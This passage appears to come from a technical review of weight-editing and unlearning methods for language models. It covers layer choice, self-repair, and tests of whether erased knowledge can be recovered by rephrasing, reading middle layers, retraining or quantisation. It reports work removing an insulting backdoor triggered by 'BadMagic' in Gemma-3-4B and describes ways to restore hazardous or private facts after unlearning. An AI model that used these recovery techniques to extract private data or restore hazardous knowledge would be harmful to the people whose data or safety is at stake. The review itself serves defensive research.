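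$$h'_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{final}} + Px + \sum_{j>l}\big(\Delta a^{(j)} + \Delta m^{(j)}\big)$$

where $\Delta a^{(j)}$ and $\Delta m^{(j)}$ are the resulting changes in the attention and feed-forward outputs of later layers. The formula controls only $Px$. The original $h_{\text{final}}$ still contains everything that other layers contribute to the unwanted output. If three layers each add 2 to a token's logit, deleting one contribution leaves the other 4. The changes in later layers can also work against the edit, because those layers compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.

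Attention can bypass the edited layer by copying words from the prompt, which may be why a model edited with ProFS repeated the user's swearword.

The normalisation step before the output head also weakens an edit that removes something. For example, if the residual stream is $(4, 3)$, the first coordinate stands for the unwanted token, and normalisation scales the vector to length 1, then the token's score is $4/5 = 0.8$. Removing a contribution of $(2, 0)$ leaves $(2, 3)$, whose length is about 3.6, so the score falls to 0.55. It would have fallen to 0.4 if the vector were still divided by 5. Normalisation has restored almost 40% of the loss, even with no change in any other layer's output. When an edit adds a large vector, normalisation instead makes every other contribution smaller.

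An edit to the output head avoids all these problems because no layers follow it.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer by causal tracing, the experiment in which they scrambled a subject's name and restored one internal vector at a time. This assumed that the best place to edit a fact is where restoration has the most effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing results barely predicted which feed-forward layer was best for replacing a fact. Some layers worked well for most facts, wherever tracing had located them. Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, including erasing facts, and found a relation between tracing and editing success in only one. Even there, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

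This can happen because tracing finds vectors that carry a fact when the model works normally, while an edit only has to write a strong enough signal at some point from which later layers will pass it on. That point can be before or after the place where the fact is stored.

Studies of ablation, in which researchers switch off part of a running model, give another reason for caution. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they removed the output of one attention layer, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, saw this self-repair after removing single attention heads in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and some of it came from the normalisation effect described above. An ablation can therefore understate how much a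 component contributes, and an edit that only deletes a contribution may achieve less than its formula suggests. These studies do not measure how much a model compensates for a closed-form edit, which may push the output in a new direction instead of deleting something.

*TULIP*, a later paper, suggests that the best layer also differs between inputs. It trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the invented authors in TOFU and another on all except those to be forgotten. The second model still predicted 61% of the answer tokens about the omitted authors correctly, since many tokens are easy to guess. When *TULIP* copied the residual stream at one layer and one position from the first model into the second, the second model predicted every token correctly.

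That result is unsurprising for the last layers, where little computation remains. The earliest layer at which the transplant worked is more informative, and it varied widely between tokens. The answer was settled many layers earlier for some tokens than for others, so an edit at one fixed layer may come too late for some and too early for others.

TULIP therefore chooses a layer for each input. It applies the output head to the residual stream at every layer and picks the earliest layer from which the token to be forgotten remains the top prediction through the final layer. Training then makes the normalised residual stream at that layer orthogonal to the token's row in the output head. The table compares TULIP with LUNAR and RMU, which both use a fixed layer. RMU pushes the residual stream towards a random direction. The scores are p-values, which are near 0 when a model clearly differs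 from a retrained one.

| Model and forget set | TULIP | LUNAR | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TOFU-5% | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TOFU-10% | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU-5% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU-10% | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

TULIP differs from the other two methods in its target as well as its choice of layer, so the table does not isolate the effect of layer choice. However, Kim and colleagues report that existing methods improved when they adopted the per-input choice of layer. TULIP uses gradient descent, but an engineer could apply the same idea with a formula by grouping the forget keys by layer and solving one ridge regression for each group.

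### Dividing an edit between layers

MEMIT spreads each edit over several neighbouring layers. It first finds a target $z$ for the residual stream after the last of these layers. It then works upwards, and at each layer it reruns the model, measures how far the current residual stream $h$ still is from the target, and divides that distance by the number of layers left. With $L$ layers to edit, the $j$-th layer has to supply

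$$r^{(j)} = \frac{z - h}{L - j + 1}$$

With five layers, the first covers a fifth of the distance, the second a quarter of what remains, and so on. If each layer covered its share exactly, the remaining distance would shrink to 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of the original.

*DOW-KE*, published in August 2026, tested AlphaEdit, which divides the work in the same way, on layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B. About a third of the distance remained after the last layer. Each layer delivered only about half of its share because its formula also has to protect other keys. The changes then altered direction as they passed up through the layers. The cosine between a change as written and the same change on arrival fell by a factor of roughly 0.73 per layer.

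By a rough calculation, these two losses are enough to explain the gap. If each layer delivers half its share and 73% of that survives each further layer, 97% of the distance remains after the first layer, 92% after the second, then 84%, 69% and 34% after the next three. The first layer closes only 3% of the distance and the last about 34%. Editing the last layer alone would leave 50%, so the four earlier layers help only a little.

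Making the edit larger does not solve the problem. When *DOW-KE* multiplied the whole edit by a larger constant, it changed facts more reliably but did more damage to related facts. The best overall score came at 0.9 times the original size, which suggests that the missing third does little harm by itself. AlphaEdit still changed 98.9% of facts in the main comparison, probably because the gradient search sets a stronger target than necessary. The gap mostly makes an edit's strength hard to predict.

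Two earlier fixes changed the targets. BLUE edits only the first and last layers of the range and searches for a separate target at each. FE finds a target at the first layer and runs the model forwards to get matching targets for the others. The layers still produced only about half of the change needed to reach FE's targets, so the shortfall seems to come from the formula itself.

*DOW-KE* therefore computes only part of the edit in closed form. The usual edit to a layer is a product $\Delta W = RB$, where $B$ depends on the keys and the protected statistics, and the columns of $R$ are the changes assigned to that layer. *DOW-KE* keeps a similar $B$ but finds $R$ for all layers together by gradient descent, using the finished model's predictions. The table shows results, in percent, for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

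| Method | Original wording | Rephrased | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| BLUE | 99.9 | 97.3 | 75.2 |
| DOW-KE | 99.9 | 96.6 | 78.9 |

Much of the gain on related subjects may not come from optimising the layers together. *DOW-KE* also uses a different rule for choosing which input directions to protect, and AlphaEdit with that rule scored 77.6% on related subjects. At nearly the same level of protection, optimising the layers together raised success on rephrased prompts from 90.1% to 95.6%, which is a better estimate of its contribution. In GPT-2 XL, BLUE had the better overall score.

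GROM and NEEDLE also rerun the model after each edited layer, but the benefit can be small. When Kim and colleagues applied NEEDLE's edits in a single step, harmful responses rose by 7.1 percentage points instead of 5.8, and attack success stayed at 3%. The procedure runs in only one direction, so it can't correct an early layer after a later one falls short.

### Choosing components with a steering vector

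An edit can also be spread over selected attention heads and individual neurons. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a separate steering vector for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. Each vector $v$ is the average difference between that part's outputs during responses that show a desired behaviour and during responses that do not.

Let $W_i$ be the output matrix of one attention head, or the output vector of one neuron, and let $\mu_i$ be its average input. Its score is the cosine between $v$ and its average output:

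$$g_i = \cos(v,\, W_i\mu_i)$$

The edit to that component is

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\frac{v\,(v^TW_i)}{\|v\|\,\|v^TW_i\|}, \qquad \lambda_i = \text{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\alpha,\; 0)}{\rho\,(1-\alpha)}$$

The settings $\rho$ and $\alpha$ control the total strength and how many components stay unedited. For example, if $\rho\alpha = 0.2$ and $\rho(1-\alpha) = 0.1$, components with scores of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 get strengths of 3, −1 and 0. The first writes more along $v$, the second opposes $v$ less, and the third does not change.

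ProFS subtracts the product $v\,(v^TW_i)$ to delete a direction. Steer2Edit adds or subtracts a different amount of the same product in each component. Each amount depends only on that component's score, so the formula ignores how the edits affect one another. Sun and colleagues make up for this by trying several settings and keeping those that work best on validation data.

The selected components differed between behaviours. To make models refuse harmful requests or prefer true answers, the best settings mainly changed a few attention heads. To shorten written reasoning, they changed neurons in many layers, and two steering methods that act at a single layer barely shortened it. Sun and colleagues set the strengths for attention and feed-forward components separately, so the split between them reflects what worked in validation and does not prove where a behaviour is stored. The results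 still suggest that the down-projection is not always the best target. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, they report that Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening reasoning.

### Which depth works best

Batorski and colleagues give the most direct comparison of layer ranges for unlearning. GROM ranks layers by how much their outputs raise the logits of distinctive forgotten tokens, compared with tokens in the retain set, and edits a band of neighbouring layers whose average on this measure is high. For the comparison, the researchers changed only which layers they edited. The table gives overall scores, with the number of edited layers in brackets.

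| Edited layers | TOFU-5% | TOFU-10% | MUSE News | MUSE Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.40 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| Selected band | 0.79 (6) | 0.75 (5) | 55.5 (4) | 76.3 (4) |
| Last layer of the band | 0.71 (1) | 0.67 (1) | 42.4 (1) | 58.9 (1) |
| Last two layers of the band | 0.72 (2) | 0.72 (2) | 44.2 (2) | 64.7 (2) |
| Band extended downwards | 0.74 (12) | 0.74 (8) | 45.5 (8) | 72.3 (8) |
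| First layers of the model | 0.49 (6) | 0.49 (5) | 45.8 (4) | 46.5 (4) |
| Random layers | 0.49 (6) | 0.71 (5) | 49.1 (4) | 71.6 (4) |

The selected band scored best on every benchmark, and editing the first layers destroyed the model's usefulness. The comparison between one layer and several is less clear, because MEMIT divides a fixed change between its layers, while GROM sets the full push against the forgotten tokens as the target at each one. The total target is therefore four times as large for four layers as for one, and the strength was tuned for the selected band. Retuning it might improve the other results, with a stronger push for a single layer and a weaker one for a wider band.

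In the hazardous biology test, GROM edited only layer 8 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, but accuracy on the hazardous questions fell nearly to chance. Batorski and colleagues chose that layer based on earlier work and did not compare it with others. One layer was probably enough because this edit doesn't target particular tokens. It pushes the residual stream in a random direction well before the model settles on an answer, so all the later layers compute from a corrupted input. An edit against particular tokens works more directly near the output, where fewer layers can alter its effect. Hakimi and colleagues found a similar pattern with Output Vector Editing (OVE), their method for memorised passages. OVE made 84% to 91% of its changes in the last eight of OLMo-7B's 32 layers.

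Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE's default range, layers 12 to 34, with two other ranges on the insulting backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, whose trigger is "BadMagic".

| Edited layers | Attack success (%) | Capability loss (%) | Increase in harmful responses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 34 | 3 | 0.21 | 5.8 |
| 1 to 22 | 0 | 3.45 | 2.5 |
| 1 to 34 | 0 | 4.05 | 2.1 |

The first two ranges contain almost the same number of layers, so the greater capability loss comes from editing early layers rather than from editing more layers. Every later layer depends on the early ones. The early edits may also be less precise, because in a related test the trigger did not strongly shift the model's average activations until the middle layers. However, the early edits removed the last 3% of successful attacks, which remained after editing the default range, and they weakened refusals less. These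 figures come from one backdoor in one model, so other backdoors could give a different trade-off.

Hsu and colleagues tried to predict the best depth to edit before making any edits. In two models, they set each feed-forward layer's output to zero in turn and measured how much less toxic the text became. FORGE's null-space editor works between 28% and 67% of the way through a model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the largest drop in toxicity came at a depth of 67%, just inside that range, and the null-space editor reduced bias more than the output-head editor. In Qwen2.5-3B, the largest drop came at 91% to 97%, and the output-head editor did better.

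This is weak evidence for a general rule, and Hsu and colleagues call it preliminary. Two models can easily match a prediction by chance, and the two editors differ in more than depth. Moving the null-space editor to later layers in the Qwen model would be a more direct test. Self-repair could also distort the results of this kind of probe, since a layer may look unimportant only because other layers compensate when it is switched off.

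### Passages that feed-forward edits seemed unable to reach

The first version of the OVE paper reported a limit on feed-forward editing in general. According to its abstract, Hakimi and colleagues could not suppress about 14% of the passages by editing feed-forward layers alone. Switching off the attention heads that contributed most suppressed 60% to 64% of those passages, and worked best when the passage repeated words from the prompt. They concluded that most of the failures were not due to attention, but that attention edits could serve as a fallback.

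According to the same abstract, OVE's four editing modes together covered 96.5% of the passages, which would leave only 3.5% that none of them could suppress. The 14% was therefore probably the failure rate of one configuration. The first version also counted any sufficiently changed continuation as a success, so switching off important attention heads could score well whether or not those heads held memorised text.

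The revised paper's abstract and conclusion no longer mention a limit of this kind. Each of the 634 passages the model could recite had at least one feed-forward layer that contributed noticeably to the next token. The single-position version of OVE found nothing to edit in 49 of them, always because no neuron passed its filter, but the multi-position version found an edit for all 634. Only two passages withstood every feed-forward edit in the comparison. Hakimi and colleagues now attribute the failures to the choice of configuration and budget. This removes most of the evidence for a hard limit, although the strongest edits did considerable damage elsewhere, and a longer search might recover more passages.

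Attention plays a part in memorising text. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters in which only some of the weights could change. When a passage appeared once in every 50,000 training examples, a model could not memorise it by changing only its feed-forward layers or only its attention heads. When the passage appeared once in every 10,000, changing the feed-forward layers alone was enough to memorise about 40 tokens, roughly 80% of what a fully trainable model memorised. A rare passage may therefore depend on both parts of the network. If recitation needs both parts, disrupting either one could be enough to stop it, so a feed-forward edit could still work.

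## Whether removed behaviour can be recovered

An edit can suppress an answer without deleting the information behind it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define deletion without comparing the model to a retrained one. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

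$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been different, the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance.

Nobody can compute whether a real language model still contains the removed information, so researchers try to recover it. If they recover an answer that was too hard to guess, the information was still there. A failed attempt is inconclusive because the information may remain in a form that the method doesn't reach. Sampling and beam search recover many edited passages, and changing the question format recovers some facts. Other tests rephrase the question, read the model's internal state, retrain the model briefly or round its weights.

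### Rephrasing the question and reading the middle layers

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether facts could be recovered from GPT-J after ROME or MEMIT had been used to erase them. They used 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, all of which the model knew, and erased them one at a time by making the model answer "dummy". They counted a recovery attempt as successful if the true answer was among 20 candidates. This is a sensible standard for private data, since a thief can try several passwords.

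Two attacks collected candidate answers from the edited model. One applied the output head to the residual stream at middle layers and took the tokens that scored highest, or whose probability changed most from one layer to the next. The other had a separate model rephrase the prompt, then sampled the edited model's answers. After ROME edits to CounterFact facts, reading the middle layers recovered the answer in up to 38% of cases, and rephrasing did so in 29%. Even with a single guess, reading the layers succeeded 18% of the time. When the edit trained the model to give an empty reply, the highest recovery rate was 89%, for MEMIT on zsRE.

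Some of these successes may be luck. For a question about someone's mother tongue, 20 guesses cover most of the likely answers, even if the model never stored the fact.

Patil and colleagues then tried other targets for the edit. The table shows how often each kind of test recovered the answer on CounterFact and how much accuracy the model lost on neighbouring facts.

| Method and target | Middle layers (%) | Rephrasing (%) | Loss on neighbouring facts (points) |
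|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, empty reply | 36.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
| ROME, true answer less probable | 22.2 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
| ROME, middle layers uninformative | 1.7 | 27.9 | 6.3 |
| ROME, rephrased prompts included | 56.4 | 29.3 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT, empty reply | 67.1 | 49.3 | 1.0 |
| MEMIT, middle layers uninformative | 34.2 | 50.8 | 3.3 |

The "uninformative" target makes the token probabilities at each chosen layer as even as possible. With ROME, it nearly stopped recovery from the middle layers but did not reduce recovery by rephrasing. Including rephrased prompts in the edit helped only when the test used exactly the same wording. A stronger edit reduced recovery by rephrasing but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points. MEMIT's worse results may come from weaker edits, since its formula makes only part of the requested change when editing a single fact.

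Some closed-form edits necessarily fail tests that look for the removed behaviour in the middle layers, because they change only later parts of the model. When GROM erased single facts, it changed only the output head, so anyone with a copy of the original head can apply it to the final residual stream and get the original model's answer. For the MUSE novels, GROM edited the last four layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, so the earlier layers still compute exactly what they did before the edit for any given text.

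Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turn this idea into a score. They take the residual stream at layer $l$ from another model and copy it into the original model, which still knows the forgotten facts. They then measure how far the log-probability of the true answer falls. Let $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ be the fall when the copied stream comes from a model retrained without the forget set, and $\Delta_l^{\text{edit}}$ the fall when it comes from the unlearned model. The score for one fact is

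$$\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}, \qquad r_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{edit}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}} \ \text{ limited to the range 0 to 1}$$

The sums cover only layers where $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ exceeds a small threshold. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retrained model. As a check, a 1-billion-parameter model that had seen half of the forget set scored 0.50. In tests on models with and without the forgotten knowledge, the score separated the two groups better than any of the 19 other measures.

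The eight unlearning methods in that study all use fine-tuning, so the study has no scores for closed-form edits. But $\Delta_l^{\text{edit}}$ must be zero at every layer before the first edited one, because the copied stream is identical to the original there. GROM's edit for the novels could therefore contribute to the score only in the last four layers.

### Old facts in edited models

The original answer often remains in the model after a successful ROME or MEMIT edit, as Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) showed in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They replaced facts in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then used the original answers to 3,000 facts to train a single mask for each combination of model and editing method. Each mask sets the same entries of an edited matrix to zero, whichever fact the edit changed.

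The masks also worked on edits they had not been trained on. The edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7% of cases before masking, and in 68% to 82% of unseen edits after it. In 60% to 78% of unseen edits, the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's. Each mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer. The masks did not contain the missing facts, so the rest of the model must still have held most of them.

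Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits work by drawing excessive attention to a strong new signal. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 4.55 to the answer's logit for new facts and 0.13 for the original ones. Attention in later layers then favoured the new answer, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. When a mask was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

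Part of the change in attention is expected, because ROME edits the vector at the subject's name and only attention can carry a change from there to the position where the model predicts the answer. The original facts survive whether or not this explanation is correct. The experiments covered edits that replace an answer, not edits that produce refusals or empty replies, and did not include AlphaEdit.

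### Retraining on part of the forgotten material

Retraining is harder to interpret as a test because it can teach a model the facts again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by splitting the facts to be unlearned into two groups, chosen so that learning one would not help a model infer the other. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn both groups, retrained it on one, and tested it on the other. If the model can then recall the second group, it must have kept those facts.

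Each dataset had 628 multiple-choice questions for retraining and 157 for testing. Three of the datasets covered facts from the model's original training: the years of historical events, general exam questions, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP. The unlearning methods were RMU and two others that fine-tune the model to make the true answers less likely or to give wrong ones. The measure was

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

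For facts learned in the original training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% when unlearning had reduced accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%. This rate slightly overstates the recovery because guessing already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean that about four-fifths of the accuracy above guessing had returned.

A fourth dataset contained the birthdays of invented people, which the researchers taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, not much better than guessing. Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove. TOFU's facts about invented authors also come from fine-tuning, so good results on that benchmark may not carry over to facts a model learned in its original training.

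Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could find information they knew was hidden. They taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them using only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. They warn that the test could still miss facts that a method hides separately in different parts of the model. The success of a single mask suggests that ROME's edits have a common weakness, even though ROME computes a separate key for each fact.

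### Why retraining works

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on the directions in which a model's internal vectors vary. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few directions accounted for most of the variation in feed-forward activations on forgotten text. Unlearning mostly changed the vectors along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Retraining reversed less of the change along minor directions.

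Their simplified analysis treats the model as linear around its current weights. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $T$ the number of retraining steps, the share of the change that retraining reverses is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

for some constant $c$. By the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only 3% along another with a hundredth of the variance. Retraining on some facts restores others because they share the dominant directions.

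Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the average direction and the leading directions of variation from the unlearning objective. They tested this on a method that, like ZeroUnlearn, aims to make feed-forward outputs orthogonal to the original ones, but uses gradient descent. The original model scored 64.0% on WMDP's biology questions.

| Method | After unlearning (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
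| Orthogonal outputs | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Dominant directions removed from the objective | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| Dominant directions removed from the gradients | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| Both | 22.8 | 26.4 |

Changing the objective alone hardly helped. Most of the improvement came from an earlier technique that filters the gradients, but combining the two brought the result close to random guessing. The combination lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by less than one point.

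This is a reason to doubt edits that give all forgotten inputs the same shift. LUNAR pushes every forget question towards refusal along one vector, and GROM's edit for hazardous biology pushes every forget position along one random vector. Retraining on a few of the forgotten facts could teach the model the opposite shift, which would restore the other facts too. Experiments would need to confirm this, since Xiao and colleagues studied only unlearning by gradient descent.

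### Knowledge in the token embeddings

Feed-forward edits also leave the token embeddings unchanged. These are the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer, and they encode some knowledge. The embedding for "Hogwarts", for example, already links the word to other words from the Harry Potter novels. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) describes a method called EMBER that removes such links.

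EMBER first approximates each embedding $e_t$ as a weighted sum of directions $z_i$, each shared by a small group of tokens. It finds the directions and weights by repeatedly solving least-squares problems. After identifying the set $F$ of directions that belong to the unwanted concept, it subtracts their contribution:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

Here $Y_{i,t}$ is the weight of direction $i$ in token $t$, and $\delta$ sets the strength. The edit affects only tokens specific to the concept, at most 174 of them in Llama-3.1-8B.

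Suslik and colleagues erased 18 concepts, one at a time, and then retrained each model on a few paragraphs about the erased concept. They combined EMBER with RMU, with another fine-tuning method called CRISP, and with SNMF, which projects concept directions out of the feed-forward weights. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concepts. The unedited model scored 84.4%.

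| Method | After erasure (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 |

RMU scored almost the same with and without EMBER before retraining, but the scores differed afterwards. The last row is the best evidence here that direct weight edits can withstand retraining. However, combining RMU with EMBER lowered accuracy on similar topics from 92.4% to 76.4%.

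A low score after an embedding edit may be partly because the model can no longer interpret the question. When prompted for the main character in Harry Potter, an edited Gemma model responded with a request for more context. The facts could remain in later layers, even though the English words that used to retrieve them no longer do. Suslik and colleagues edited only English tokens, so a question in another language might still retrieve the facts. In models that use one matrix for both the embeddings and the output head, somebody could also restore the embeddings by copying the unedited head over them.

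### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. People do this routinely, with no intention of recovering anything. For $N$ bits, a simple version rounds each weight $w$ in a group to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight is 0.8, 4-bit quantization rounds weights in steps of 0.1, so a weight of 0.32 becomes 0.3. If unlearning had moved that weight to 0.34, it would still round to 0.3, and the change would disappear. A move to 0.36 would survive because it rounds to 0.4. At 8 bits the step is only 0.006, so even the smaller change survives.

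*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested fine-tuning methods that protect a retain set. These methods tend to change the weights very little. The unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that 8-bit models generally stayed much closer to the full-precision results than 4-bit models did.

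Batorski and colleagues ran the 4-bit test on GROM and SimNPO. Each cell gives the score on MUSE Books before and after quantisation.

| Model | Recites the novels | Knows facts from the novels | Knows retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.6 → 94.5 | 58.3 → 36.2 | 67.0 → 50.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 → 14.1 | 28.9 → 24.5 | 74.5 → 62.1 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 → 72.5 | 0.0 → 34.0 | 48.3 → 52.4 |
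| GROM | 2.4 → 2.9 | 36.9 → 29.4 | 65.6 → 45.1 |

Quantisation undid most of SimNPO's unlearning and restored some of the knowledge that SimNPO was meant to retain but had damaged, whereas GROM's edit survived. On MUSE News, quantisation raised SimNPO's recitation score from 2.3 to 38.7 and lowered GROM's from 15.7 to 13.5. This gives GROM a practical advantage for anyone who plans to distribute a quantised model.

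The test measures whether an edit is large compared with the rounding step, so it doesn't support the conclusion Batorski and colleagues draw from it, that GROM removes the content rather than hiding it. An edit to the output head that lowered the logit of "wand" by 50 would easily survive rounding but leave every hidden state unchanged. GROM edits only four matrices and pushes strongly against the forgotten tokens, so its changes to individual weights are probably much larger than SimNPO's. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) counts the share of edited weights that round to a new value and finds that edits concentrated in selected layers survive better than diffuse ones.

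Other methods also pass the test. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, plain gradient ascent passes only because it has ruined the model. MASC, the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), scored 0.9 for reciting the novels after 4-bit quantisation, lower than GROM's score.

A falling score after quantisation is not evidence that knowledge was deleted. Lee and colleagues note in their work on unlearning depth that rounding can worsen a model's writing regardless of the knowledge it holds. Even the unedited model's score for facts from the novels fell by more than a third after rounding. The GROM model also had more knowledge of the novels than the retrained model before either was rounded.

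Retraining would be a more informative test. Batorski and colleagues mention it only in their review of earlier work and report no such test for GROM, so their claim of removal remains unproven.

### When suppression is enough

Many engineers don't need to delete information from a model completely. Deeb and Roger say that deletion may be more than safety requires, and that making the information hard enough to access could be sufficient. It is difficult to know how hard is enough, because a method that has resisted every attack tried so far may fail against a new one.

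Ordinary use is a reasonable test of whether an edit has removed a nuisance behaviour, such as swearing at customers, repeating text until the model reaches its length limit, or refusing harmless requests. Users have little reason to bring these behaviours back, and an occasional lapse does limited harm. Testing should still cover the exact version that users will run, because quantisation or later fine-tuning could accidentally reverse the edit.

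Weight editing alone is not enough to protect private data. A single successful extraction can expose a person's address permanently, and an attacker can attempt one by rephrasing a question, without access to the weights. Patil and colleagues recovered answers by rephrasing questions in more than a quarter of cases, even after the edit that best protected the middle layers. A company that runs the model on its own servers can reduce the risk by adding filters and limiting repeated questions, but it could not honestly tell the person that the data is gone.

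Suppression gives the least protection when the knowledge is hazardous and the model's weights are public. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it or compare it with an unedited copy, and the developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. If the unedited version is also public, even perfect deletion from the edited version gives no protection, because people can use the unedited one.
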